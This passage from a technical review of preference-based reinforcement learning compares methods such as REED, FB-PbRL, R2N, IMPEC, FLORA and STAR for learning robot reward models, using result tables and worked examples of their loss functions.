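| Quadruped, walk | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10–0.14 |

Augmentation accounts for some of the gain, but REED did clearly better than augmentation on Walker and Quadruped. On Walker with 50 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.06 with or without augmentation, while REED scored 0.18 with the distillation loss and 0.28 with the contrastive loss. Cheetah provides little evidence either way, because every method did badly. On Cheetah with 250 labels, augmentation scored 0.14 and REED with the distillation loss scored 0.07, contrary to Metcalf and colleagues' claim that REED always outperformed augmentation.

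The control used standard random crops and colour jitter, without the motion mask that Verma and Kambhampati proposed, so it shows only that next-state prediction can beat ordinary augmentation. There was also only one version of the control, with a lower learning rate than REED's, so better-tuned augmentation might have narrowed the gap.

REED also improved on PEBBLE in six manipulation tasks with image inputs, though these experiments had no augmentation control. Averaged over four label budgets, the score on Button Press rose from 0.24 to 0.41 with distillation and to 0.35 with the contrastive loss. On Window Open, it rose from 0.25 to 0.40 with distillation and to 0.44 with the contrastive loss. Sweep Into remained almost unsolved, with scores of 0.11 or less.

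### The new architecture on its own

Metcalf and colleagues ran a second control with joint readings. They gave PEBBLE the new architecture, with separate encoders for state and action, but left out the prediction task. The scores below are averages over all six scripted teachers:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New architecture alone | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 250 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
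| | 500 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| | 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | 20,000 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| | 20,000 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

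On the two locomotion tasks, the new architecture made little difference or slightly lowered the score, but adding next-state prediction raised it a lot. This supports the claim that the improvement on these tasks comes from learning the dynamics.

On the manipulation tasks, the new architecture alone beat PEBBLE at all eight budgets in the table. This contradicts Metcalf and colleagues' conclusion that it does about as well as PEBBLE's architecture or slightly worse on all four tasks. It also beat contrastive REED at every budget on Button Press and at two of the four on Sweep Into. With joint readings, most of REED's advantage on manipulation therefore seems to come from encoding states and actions separately, and next-state prediction may even have reduced it on Button Press. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but the architecture's advantage over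 PEBBLE is consistent.

### Why the distillation version collapsed

With joint readings, distillation REED failed on both manipulation tasks, and the results tables list "Collapses" instead of a score. In representation collapse, the encoder gives every state the same encoding. The prediction then always matches the target, so the distillation loss reaches its minimum of −1 even though the encoding contains no information. A reward model built on this encoding cannot distinguish good segments from bad ones.

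Collapse is a known danger of training a network to predict its own encodings. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies two safeguards: training the predictor faster than the encoder, and stopping gradients from flowing through the target. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves that a stop-gradient prevents collapse in linear models. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier experiments by Chen and He in which the stop-gradient was critical to avoiding collapse. Distillation REED collapsed despite its stop-gradient, which does not contradict the proof because REED's networks are not linear.

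Metcalf and colleagues attribute the collapse of distillation to the similarity of the observations. The robot arm in Meta-World moves slowly, so successive states are almost identical. Across the whole replay buffer, the average cosine similarity between observations was 0.9 for joint readings and 0.7 for images. Distillation did not collapse with images.

If two successive encodings have a cosine similarity of 0.99, a network that ignores the action and predicts no change already has a loss of −0.99. Learning exactly what the action does would improve the loss by only 0.01, so training puts little pressure on the network to keep the information needed to predict the action's effect. In the 2022 version of their work, Metcalf and colleagues say the network passes the state through unchanged, but in the 2023 version they say it encodes every state as a constant and ignores the action. Neither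 solution captures how actions change the state.

The contrastive loss is sensitive to small differences in cosine similarity. At a temperature of 0.005, a gap of 0.01 changes the ratio of two exponentials by a factor of exp(0.01 / 0.005) = 7.4. A constant encoding also has a high loss, because the prediction matches its own target no better than any other prediction does. With 100 other predictions in the sum, the loss would be log 100 = 4.6.

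A network can avoid collapse without learning the dynamics. In Meta-World, the joint readings include the position of the goal, which differs between episodes. A network can often identify the correct next state by matching the goal, without learning how the arm moves. In the 2022 version, Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this is why REED's gains on manipulation are small, which is consistent with the strong results of the new architecture alone.

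With image inputs on Meta-World, they made the prediction task harder by predicting five steps ahead instead of one. On Sweep Into, they also ran it only at every fifth reward update, because otherwise the encoder overfitted to the task and the reward model predicted preferences less accurately.

### Reusing the learned reward

Metcalf and colleagues also froze the learned reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. They used the distillation version and reported the results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

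New policies trained on rewards learned with REED did better than those trained on rewards learned with PEBBLE alone. On Quadruped with more than 200 labels, new policies did better than the policies that had trained alongside the reward model, and they learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. On Walker, new policies usually did slightly worse than those trained alongside the reward model, with or without REED. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the Walker reward models had overfitted to the transitions they were trained on.

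The Quadruped result is encouraging because McKinney and colleagues had found that some frozen rewards train new policies very badly. However, the new policies in the Quadruped test faced the same tasks and physics as the old ones, so it does not show whether the reward would still work with a heavier robot or a slippery floor, where the dynamics the encoder had learned would be wrong.

Metcalf and colleagues also measured how much the predicted reward of each stored transition changed from one update to the next. REED's predictions changed less than PEBBLE's with small label budgets, and by a similar amount with 500 or more labels. Steadier rewards make policy training easier because the policy has less to adjust to after each update. But a stable reward model can still be inaccurate, since one that gave every state the same reward would be perfectly stable.

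### Choosing what the encoding keeps

Next-state prediction keeps whatever helps predict the future, even if people do not care about it. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead find out what matters to people by showing them three trajectories and asking which two are most similar. Someone who cares only about a robot arm's distance from a laptop will pair two trajectories that stay far from the laptop, even if the arm takes very different paths.

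For a similar pair P₁ and P₂ and an odd one out N, the loss is

L = max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two trajectory encodings and α is a margin. If the similar pair is at distance 3, each is at distance 2 from N and the margin is 1, both terms equal 2 and the loss is 4. Training pulls the pair together and pushes N away until both terms are zero. A reward model then learns from ordinary preferences, using the encoding as its input. The same encoding can serve several people with different preferences, as long as they care about the same features.

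In one simulation, each robot arm trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, while the simulated person cared about only four features, such as whether the arm held a cup upright. SIRL's encoding matched the relevant features better than encodings learned without human input, and the reward models built on it generalised better. In a study with real users, the improvement was statistically significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement partly to the difficulty of judging robot trajectories on a screen. Some users also struggled to weigh one feature against another, so their similarity judgements may have reflected their preferences. The similarity judgements also take people's time, whereas REED's transitions require no work from the teacher.

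In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use written instructions to separate task information from other details in videos of robots performing tasks. Their method, DiTaR, learns without preference labels and builds two encodings in turn. A network first reconstructs later frames using the first encoding and the instruction. Since the instruction already conveys the task, this encoding tends to hold other details, such as the lighting. They then freeze the network and remove the instruction, so the second encoding has to supply the missing task information from the video.

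DiTaR then learns to predict the second encoding from the preceding frames and the instruction. If eₜ is the prediction error at time t, the reward is

rₜ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋Δ),

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. When the error falls from 0.7 to 0.2, for example, the reward is 0.819 − 0.497 = 0.322. The agent earns reward when its behaviour becomes more like the videos of the task, and loses reward when it becomes less like them.

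On 12 Meta-World tasks, DiTaR reached an average success rate of 94.3%, compared with 65.2% for ReWiND, the best competing method that learns rewards from video, and 56.8% without a learned reward. On four tasks from ManiSkill, another collection of simulated manipulation tasks, DiTaR reached 87.5%, compared with 55.0% for ReWiND and 74.6% without a learned reward. All the agents also received the benchmark's own reward, so these scores are not comparable with those of PEBBLE or REED. DiTaR learned mostly from large collections of robot videos, whereas its competitors learned only from expert videos of the benchmark tasks.

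### Later uses of dynamics in preference learning

REED uses dynamics to shape the inputs to the reward. A model of the environment can also help divide a segment's reward among its steps. In Hindsight PRIOR, Verma and Metcalf train a transformer to predict what comes next, which it does by assigning an attention weight to each earlier step. They assume that the steps with high weights are the ones that influenced the teacher.

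If the predicted rewards over a four-step segment sum to 2.0 and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the target rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4. An additional loss moves the predicted rewards towards these targets. Compared with earlier methods, this raised the true reward earned by 20% on average on Meta-World and by 15% on the Control Suite.

The assumption can fail because a step can be informative without being good. If a robot stumbles in an otherwise good clip, the stumble may be the most useful step for predicting what follows. Because every target has the same sign as the segment's total, the additional loss would then raise the stumble's reward, and only the preference labels could correct this.

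*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to extending REED's idea, although its method, FB-PbRL, learns from fixed recordings instead of new interaction. REED mainly predicts the next step, while FB-PbRL learns the successor measure, which is how often a policy will visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. The successor measure makes returns easy to calculate for any reward. If the discounted number of visits to a goal is 5, and the goal is worth 1 and every other state 0, the return is 5.

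FB-PbRL splits the successor measure into two encodings, one for the starting point and policy and one for the states visited. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the second encoding. If b₁ and b₂ are the average encodings of two segments, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is

P = exp(z · b₁) / (exp(z · b₁) + exp(z · b₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a list of weights z in place of a neural network. With the encodings fixed, the algorithm only has to find a few hundred weights, and the loss has no false minima where the search could get stuck. A second stage also uses the preferences to adjust the encodings, because the original encodings may not distinguish the behaviour that matters for a particular task.

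Yang and colleagues gave all methods 2,000 preference pairs from a scripted teacher. Average returns over four tasks for each robot, from five runs, were:

| Robot | Best earlier preference method | FB-PbRL, fixed encodings | FB-PbRL, adjusted encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 253.8 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| Point mass | 337.5 | 69.1 | 570.8 |

When Yang and colleagues combined the same encodings with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, the average on Walker was 600.6, lower than with the full method but more than twice the best earlier result. The encodings learned from dynamics therefore seem to account for more of the improvement than the new way of fitting preferences does.

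Cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on Quadruped by only about 10%. With real human labels, the results of FB-PbRL and its competitors were closer. FB-PbRL scored 71.2 on a Meta-World button task, against 70.0 for the best competitor. On two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, it scored higher on one (89.0 to 75.1) and lower on the other (70.2 to 76.3).

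In the point mass task, a simple object has to move to a corner of an area. FB-PbRL averaged 926.6 when the goal was the top left corner but only 6.2 when it was the bottom right, which the recordings rarely visited. An encoder cannot learn how the environment behaves in places its data do not cover, and there were too few preferences about those places to make up for this.

*RENEW* (2026) uses preferences about how the environment behaves, rather than what the agent should do, to correct errors in a learned model of the environment. It shows a teacher pairs of simulated segments that the model is uncertain about, then trains the model to make the preferred segment more likely.

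## Making the reward model ignore irrelevant features

Tien and colleagues could delete the distractor features in Reacher only because they knew the true reward. Other researchers have tried to limit the influence of distractors with less knowledge of the task:

| Approach | How it works | What someone must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse network | Keeps only some of the connections to the inputs and moves them during training | Roughly how many connections the network can do without |
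| Chosen comparisons | Asks the teacher about behaviour that separates a cause from a false cue | No list of false cues, but the available behaviour must include cases where the cue fails |
| Restricted input | Gives the reward model only certain information, such as the positions of objects | Which objects matter, and which of their properties do not |

### Two features that always agree

The two-box task described by Hwang and colleagues, in which the larger box is always red, shows why the approaches differ. Let x be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and let z be 1 for red and 0 for blue. The true reward depends only on x. The reward model is r̂ = w₁x + w₂z, and the teacher always prefers the large red box to the small blue one. The predicted rewards of the two boxes differ by w₁ + w₂, so the labels constrain only the sum of the weights.

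| Weight on size, w₁ | Weight on colour, w₂ | Loss, large red preferred to small blue | Sum of absolute weights | Loss, large blue preferred to small red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 2 | 2.127 |

L1 regularisation, a common way to make a model sparse, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for all three models here. A limit of one connection would rule out the middle row but would not favour size over colour. Growing connections where the gradient is largest does not help either, because x and z are identical in the data and so have the same gradients, leaving the random starting weights to determine which feature the model keeps.

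The same problem occurs in linear regression. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) notes that when several useful variables are highly correlated, L1 regularisation tends to keep one or a few of them at random. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) explains that the method finds the right variables only under a condition that strong correlations can easily violate. *CIVIL* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in robots that imitate people. If a cup always stands next to a bowl in the training data, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well.

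One more comparison resolves the ambiguity. If the teacher prefers a large blue box to a small red one, the model that relies on size has the lowest loss. The original pairs constrain only w₁ + w₂, so even if there are a thousand of them, this one label determines how the weight is divided between the features. A mistaken label would push the weight towards colour just as strongly. A large neural network might instead memorise the new comparison as an exception and continue to rely on colour elsewhere.

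Hwang and colleagues tested a simulated version of this task with two cubes. An ordinary reward model ranked 98% of test pairs correctly when the colours matched the training data, but only 54% when they were swapped. With camera images as inputs, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually preferred the wrong cube.

### R2N and dynamic sparse training

Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, introduced R2N (Robust-to-Noise), which can be added to PEBBLE and similar algorithms. It uses dynamic sparse training, which keeps only a fraction of a layer's possible connections and changes which ones it keeps as training continues. In the reward model, R2N applies this to the first layer:

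1. Before training, it removes a random 80% of the connections from the inputs.
2. The reward model trains on the preference labels as usual.
3. After every 100 updates, R2N drops the 20% of the remaining connections whose weights are closest to zero.
4. It grows the same number of new connections, choosing the missing ones with the largest gradients. For these, a small change in weight would affect the loss most.

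On Cheetah with 90% noise, the reward model has 177 inputs and 128 neurons in its first layer, so there are about 22,700 possible connections between them. R2N keeps about 4,500 of these and replaces about 900 at a time. The growth rule in step 4 is called RigL. An older method, SET, grows new connections at random.

R2N also makes the first layers of SAC's policy and value networks sparse. The 2024 paper's settings list RigL as the growth rule for these networks too, but Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) name SET in the short version published at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

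The test comes from *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar and colleagues, 2023), which used a similar method for agents that receive the true reward. The test adds inputs that contain only noise, redrawn at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If noise makes up a share n of the enlarged state, a state with d original readings grows to about d / (1 − n) readings. At 90% noise, Cheetah's state grows from 17 readings to 171.

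With a scripted teacher that followed the true reward, the final returns, averaged over 14 runs, were:

| Task | Share of noise | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 90% | 400 | 660 | 717 |
| Walker, walk | 90% | 4,000 | 341 | 455 |
| Cheetah, run | 90% | 1,000 | 238 | 405 |
| Quadruped, walk | 70% | 4,000 | 185 | 309 |
| Humanoid, stand | 70% | 10,000 | 6 | 128 |

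R2N also improved SURF and RUNE, another extension of PEBBLE, on all five tasks. The gain on Humanoid is about twentyfold, but 128 out of a possible 1,000 is still poor.

Muslimani and colleagues varied the share of noise on Cheetah, with 1,000 labels and five runs per method:

| Share of noise | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 20% | 737 | 757 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 |
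| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

The difference in final return was statistically significant from 70% noise upwards. At 90% noise, R2N scored 373 with 100 labels, while PEBBLE scored 277 with 10,000. But giving R2N 10,000 labels raised its score only to 416, which suggests that something other than a shortage of labels limited its score.

Much of the gain comes from making the policy and value networks sparse, as they also receive the noise. On Cheetah at 90% noise, making only the reward model sparse raised the return from 238 to 265, which is within the uncertainty of five runs. Making only the policy and value networks sparse raised it to 327, and making all three sparse raised it to 385. A sparse reward model therefore seems to help mainly when the policy and value networks can also filter out the noise.

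Muslimani and colleagues applied L1 regularisation only to the reward model, and it scored 240 on Cheetah. The fair comparison is therefore with the 265 that R2N scored when applied to the reward model alone, not with the full method's 385.

Moving the connections also mattered less than the design suggests. With a fixed random set of connections, R2N scored 377 on Cheetah and 738 on Cartpole, compared with 385 and 730 for the full method. The full method's final return was significantly higher only on Humanoid, at 155 compared with 81. R2N did move connections from the noise to the useful inputs, but having fewer connections appears to explain much of its advantage over PEBBLE.

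### Random noise and real distractors

Muslimani and colleagues motivate R2N with the example of a robot that tidies a toy room while children play noisily nearby. In a real house, the noise would probably correlate with the number of toys on the floor, but in the experiments, the added inputs are unrelated to the task, to each other or to their own earlier values.

A feature that is independent noise can correlate with the preferences only by chance. With n labels, such a correlation is typically about 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 labels and 0.03 with 1,000, so more labels make it easier to recognise the feature as useless. But in the two-box task, colour remains perfectly correlated with preference no matter how many pairs of the same kind the teacher labels.

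The agent also cannot control the noise. If the reward model wrongly gives weight to a noise feature, the predicted reward becomes more erratic, but a simple error of this kind adds the same amount on average to every policy's predicted reward. In Reacher, by contrast, the agent could increase the mistaken reward by spinning its arm faster. The R2N experiments therefore test whether an agent can find useful inputs among many useless ones, but they hardly test whether it will exploit a false cue.

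A harder version of the test uses noise with the same range of values as the real readings, drawn from histograms of each reading recorded from a trained agent. With 4,000 labels and 90% noise on Cheetah, R2N's return fell from 434 to 220 and PEBBLE's from 263 to 94. On Walker, R2N did no better than PEBBLE with either 4,000 or 10,000 labels. Even this noise does not reproduce correlated distractors, because each value is drawn independently. For example, noise that imitates a joint's speed can have the right range but does not rise when the robot runs.

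### Choosing comparisons that expose a false cue

The grid-world tasks designed by Chen and colleagues contain correlated distractors. In three of them, the false cue is the still water in the agent's glass. In each of the other three, a cue holds in 90% of training environments but not in testing: the goal is in the same cell, the correct door is in the top wall, or the key the agent must fetch is yellow.

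Their method, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), builds a ranked list of recordings:

1. It trains a Bayesian neural network on randomly chosen comparisons. This network represents a distribution over possible weights, from which IMPEC draws ten plausible reward functions.
2. For each unranked recording, it estimates how much knowing the recording's place in the list would reduce the uncertainty about the weights. This reduction is the information gain.
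3. The teacher compares the recording with the highest gain to recordings already in the list until its place is clear.
4. IMPEC derives a preference between the new recording and every other one in the list, adds these preferences to the training data, and continues training.

Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, one that rewards reaching the goal and one that rewards still water. In one recording, the agent walks to the goal and stops. Both functions rank this recording near the top, so learning its true rank gives almost no information about which function is right. In another, the agent stops halfway. The still-water function ranks this recording near the top and the goal function ranks it near the bottom, so learning its true rank reveals which function is right. The information gain is log 2 = 0.69, the largest possible with two equally likely functions.

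IMPEC does not require anyone to specify that the water is irrelevant, but the collection of recordings must include one of the agent stopping in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues made such recordings scarce by limiting low-return behaviour to a tenth of the data, because real datasets tend to contain few serious failures.

Ranking also produces more training data per label. Sorting 30 recordings by binary search takes at most 119 comparisons and gives an order for all 435 possible pairs. But one mistaken answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce many wrong preferences. The experiments used few wrong labels, so they do not show how serious this problem is.

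On the four easier tasks, every method had 300 labels, and IMPEC used half of them for sorting. Apart from the gain on the lava task described earlier, the clearest improvement came when the goal moved to new positions in a lava world, where the average return rose from 3.5 to 7.2 (p = 0.01). On the task with four doors, all methods scored about 1.6, so better selection did not help there.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of IMPEC and counted failures over 25 runs:

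| Version | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random comparisons | 6 |
| IMPEC | 2 |
| IMPEC without the derived preferences | 3 |
| IMPEC with randomly chosen recordings | 4 |
| Pairs chosen by information gain, without ranking | 6 |

None of these differences from random comparisons is statistically significant. In the last row, choosing individual pairs for their information gain did no better than choosing them at random, so the selection rule seems to have helped only when combined with the ranking. In a separate test, random comparisons needed 1,500 labels to give results as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times as much data because they count only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs, but it is five times IMPEC's total number of labels.

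A teacher can also supply the missing information by giving a reason for a preference. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, converts a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space of trajectory encodings, then trains the reward model so that differences along that direction account for the preference. After training on picking and placing together, the reward model was 82% accurate on picking with swapped colours, compared with 60% for a similar model trained without reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was still 78%. The training data also contained some evidence that colour did not determine the preferences, because the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task.

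*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) separates correlated causes by changing the scene. If a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm also moves away from the cup. None of the tested models learned from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. When the robot's path stayed fixed and the laptop was moved instead, one model learned to avoid the laptop and not the cup. The researchers used corrections they generated themselves, not preferences from users, but moving the laptop has the same effect as showing a large blue box.

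### Restricting the input to objects and their movement

Blurring parts of an image leaves the colour of a large object mostly intact. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) remove appearance from the reward's input altogether. Their method, FLORA, shows that a reward with a restricted input can work in new scenes. However, FLORA learns from five demonstrations of a task rather than from preferences, so it doesn't show that such a reward could be learned from comparisons.

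A person or an object detector first marks the gripper, the object to be moved and the target in a reference image. In each new episode, FLORA finds these objects, tracks points on them in three dimensions and expresses the points' positions relative to the objects. A language model then writes short programs that estimate progress from these positions, and a numerical search adjusts the programs' thresholds and weights. A program scores well if its estimate rises during the demonstrations and it correctly identifies the stages of the task.

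The robot receives a success signal plus a reward for changes in estimated progress. This is potential-based shaping, so errors in the estimate can slow training but cannot change which policy is best, provided the success signal is correct. A reward model learned from preferences usually has no separate success signal to limit its errors in this way.

Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on a real Franka robot arm. After 20 minutes of training, policies trained with FLORA succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. Policies trained with ReWiND, the video-based method mentioned earlier, opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times, but succeeded in all 20 attempts at both tasks after 40 minutes. On a harder task, unscrewing a light bulb, FLORA policies succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour of training, while ReWiND policies never succeeded.

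To test generalisation, the researchers reused the reward for opening the box without retraining it and trained a policy for 30 minutes under each new condition:

| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by 5 × 5 cm | 0/20 | 10/20 | 20/20 |
| Position shifted by 10 × 10 cm | 0/20 | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Camera turned by almost 45° | 0/20 | 2/20 | 15/20 |
| First new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
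| Second new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 17/20 |

Besides restricting the input, FLORA replaces a neural network with a program. Xu and colleagues measured in simulation how well each reward ranked successful, partly successful and random behaviour, with 1 as a perfect ranking. Replacing the program with a neural network lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.60 under the original conditions, but only from 0.57 to 0.52 when positions changed. Using positions that were not relative to the objects lowered the second score further, to 0.47. Xu and colleagues call the program the decisive factor, but these figures suggest the choice of coordinates mattered at least as much when objects moved.

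FLORA still needs varied data. On a lever-pulling task, the ranking score for new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the usual range of positions.

### Removing an input that the reward needs

FLORA's program does not receive colour as an input, so the false colour cue in the two-box task could not affect it. But if the user wanted the red box whatever its size, the program could not learn this, and someone would have to mark the red box as the target. The method also loses necessary information when something blocks the camera's view of an object.

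Ngui and colleagues tested the preference that a robot should avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. An earlier method received positions as input but not whether the cup was open, so it learned the same behaviour for open and closed cups. Two models that received this information and could represent relations between objects made almost no error with a closed cup.

A missing input can also increase a reward model's reliance on distractors. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the model relied instead on other features that correlated with the labels. It gave more weight to one of the robot's joint angles and two parts of its action, none of which affect the true reward. It also gave more weight to the distance between the spoon and the mouth.

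This risk is milder for R2N because it can restore connections it has dropped. An input that matters only in rare events may have a small weight and lose its connections, then regain them if later labels produce a large gradient. In Muslimani and colleagues' experiments, however, the reward model stopped training halfway through each run, which fixed its connections. On Cheetah without noise, R2N's return was 710, compared with 765 for PEBBLE, which suggests that sparsity lowers performance when all the inputs are useful. R2N did better than PEBBLE on Humanoid without noise, so the effect depends on the task.

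## Preventing overfitting to few or wrong labels

A large reward network can fit a hundred labels exactly, including any that are wrong, even when it receives only relevant inputs. Some methods therefore limit how far each label can push apart the predicted rewards of two segments. Others look for patterns that many labels share.

### Why the preference loss keeps widening the gap

Let Δ be the predicted total reward of the preferred segment minus that of the other segment. The preference loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(−Δ)), and its slope with respect to Δ is −(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the teacher's choice. Since P is always below 1, the slope never reaches zero and training keeps pushing Δ up, but more weakly as Δ grows. The size of the slope falls from 0.27 at Δ = 1 to 0.00005 at Δ = 10.

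A reward model that already ranks all its training pairs correctly can still lower its loss by widening the reward gap between the segments in each pair. Doubling every reward would do this without changing any ranking or the best policy. But a network can also widen the gaps by using any feature that happens to differ between the segments, such as a joint angle that was slightly larger in most of the preferred clips. With few labels there are many such accidental features, and their effect on the rewards of unfamiliar states is arbitrary.

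Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), give the gap a finite target by smoothing the labels. Where the teacher prefers segment 1, they replace the label (1, 0) with (1 − ε, ε), where ε is a small number. The loss becomes

L = −(1 − ε) log P − ε log(1 − P).

Its slope with respect to Δ is P − (1 − ε), which is zero when P = 1 − ε. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, P / (1 − P) = exp(Δ), so the loss is lowest when

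Δ = log((1 − ε) / ε).

The best gap is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, 2.94 for ε = 0.05 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. Training moves the gap towards the best value for the chosen ε, whether it starts out smaller or larger.

Bai and colleagues argue that the ordinary loss pushes the gap between two segments' total rewards towards infinity. In their own experiments, the gap could not exceed 100, because each segment had 50 steps and a squashing function kept each reward between −1 and 1. Label smoothing with their setting of ε = 0.05 lowered the target gap from that limit to 2.94, an average difference of 0.06 per step.

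The target is the same for every pair, however clear the preference, so it cannot always be met for all pairs at once. If the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the three gaps cannot all be 2.94, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are 2.31 each and the larger one is 4.62.

Smoothing amounts to assuming that any label may be wrong with probability ε, as with B-Pref's mistake teacher. It mainly limits how far the reward model eventually moves to fit a wrong label. It does not identify the wrong labels, and it barely weakens them. If the model correctly puts one segment ahead by 5 and the label is reversed, the slope of the loss is 0.94 with smoothing and 0.99 without. The scripted teacher in STAR's online experiments made no errors, so those experiments tested learning from few labels, not from wrong ones.

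Bai and colleagues found that even smoothing with ε = 0.01 improved performance noticeably, while large values introduced bias. Larger values of ε worked best on tasks with few labels, such as Cheetah and Button Press (100 each), and smaller values worked best on Quadruped (1,000) and Sweep Into (4,000). This pattern is expected if smoothing works by reducing overfitting, which becomes less severe as the number of labels grows.

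### The two parts of STAR

STAR also changes how the policy learns. PEBBLE's agent learns a Q-function that estimates returns. The agent updates each estimate using the Q-value of the action the policy would take next, even if it has never tried that action in that state. If that Q-value is too high, the error raises the estimates for earlier states, and the policy learns to favour the overestimated actions.

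To counter this, STAR trains a second Q-function that uses only next actions recorded in the replay buffer. It converts these more conservative values into a reference policy, which gives actions with higher values a higher probability, and penalises the main policy for diverging from it. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the reward model's training data, without success, but their penalty relied on a fixed classifier, whereas STAR updates its reference as the buffer grows.

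Bai and colleagues removed each part in turn. Cheetah scores are returns and the others are success rates in per cent:

| Task | Neither part | Smoothed labels only | Policy penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window Open | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Sweep Into | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |

The policy penalty alone helped more than smoothing alone on all three tasks, so only part of STAR's advantage over PEBBLE comes from its reward regularisation. Adding smoothing to the policy penalty still gained 104 points on Cheetah, 15 on Window Open and 21.5 on Sweep Into. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

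Plots of the learned and true rewards over time on Cheetah and Window Open give more direct evidence about the reward model. With smoothing, the learned reward followed the true one more closely and fluctuated less. The plots cover behaviour from a policy trained with STAR, so they do not show how accurate the reward is on the poor or unfamiliar behaviour a new policy would produce while learning.

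Bai and colleagues also report that Q-values on Cheetah were 7% higher with STAR than the values calculated from the true reward, compared with 32% higher with SURF and 25% with Meta-Reward-Net. Preference comparisons do not determine the zero point of a learned reward, and smoothing changes its scale, so these percentages depend on how the Q-values were made comparable with the true-reward values.

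### STAR on fixed recordings

Bai and colleagues also tested STAR offline, training on fixed recordings with real human preferences, mostly from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots. They claim an average improvement of 29.7% over the best existing methods on D4RL, but their own results do not support this:

| Tasks | Preference Transformer | IPL | DTR | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
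| D4RL, maze navigation | 49.35 | 16.72 | 55.85 | 58.67 |
| D4RL, locomotion | 83.72 | 79.13 | 88.66 | 91.52 |
| Robosuite, manipulation | 74.66 | 79.3 | 74.26 | 77.0 |

The strongest competitor on D4RL is DTR, an offline method that balances predicted rewards against staying close to successful recordings. STAR's average is higher than DTR's by less than three points on both the maze and locomotion tasks, which is a gain of 5% and 3% respectively. Its gains over Preference Transformer, which scores each step taking earlier steps into account, are 19% and 9%. IPL, which learns no separate reward model, did better than STAR on the manipulation tasks.

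The maze results also varied widely, with standard deviations between 10 and 17 points for STAR. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) left these mazes out of their experiments in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* because earlier researchers had reported a critical bug.

### Testing rewards through the Q-function

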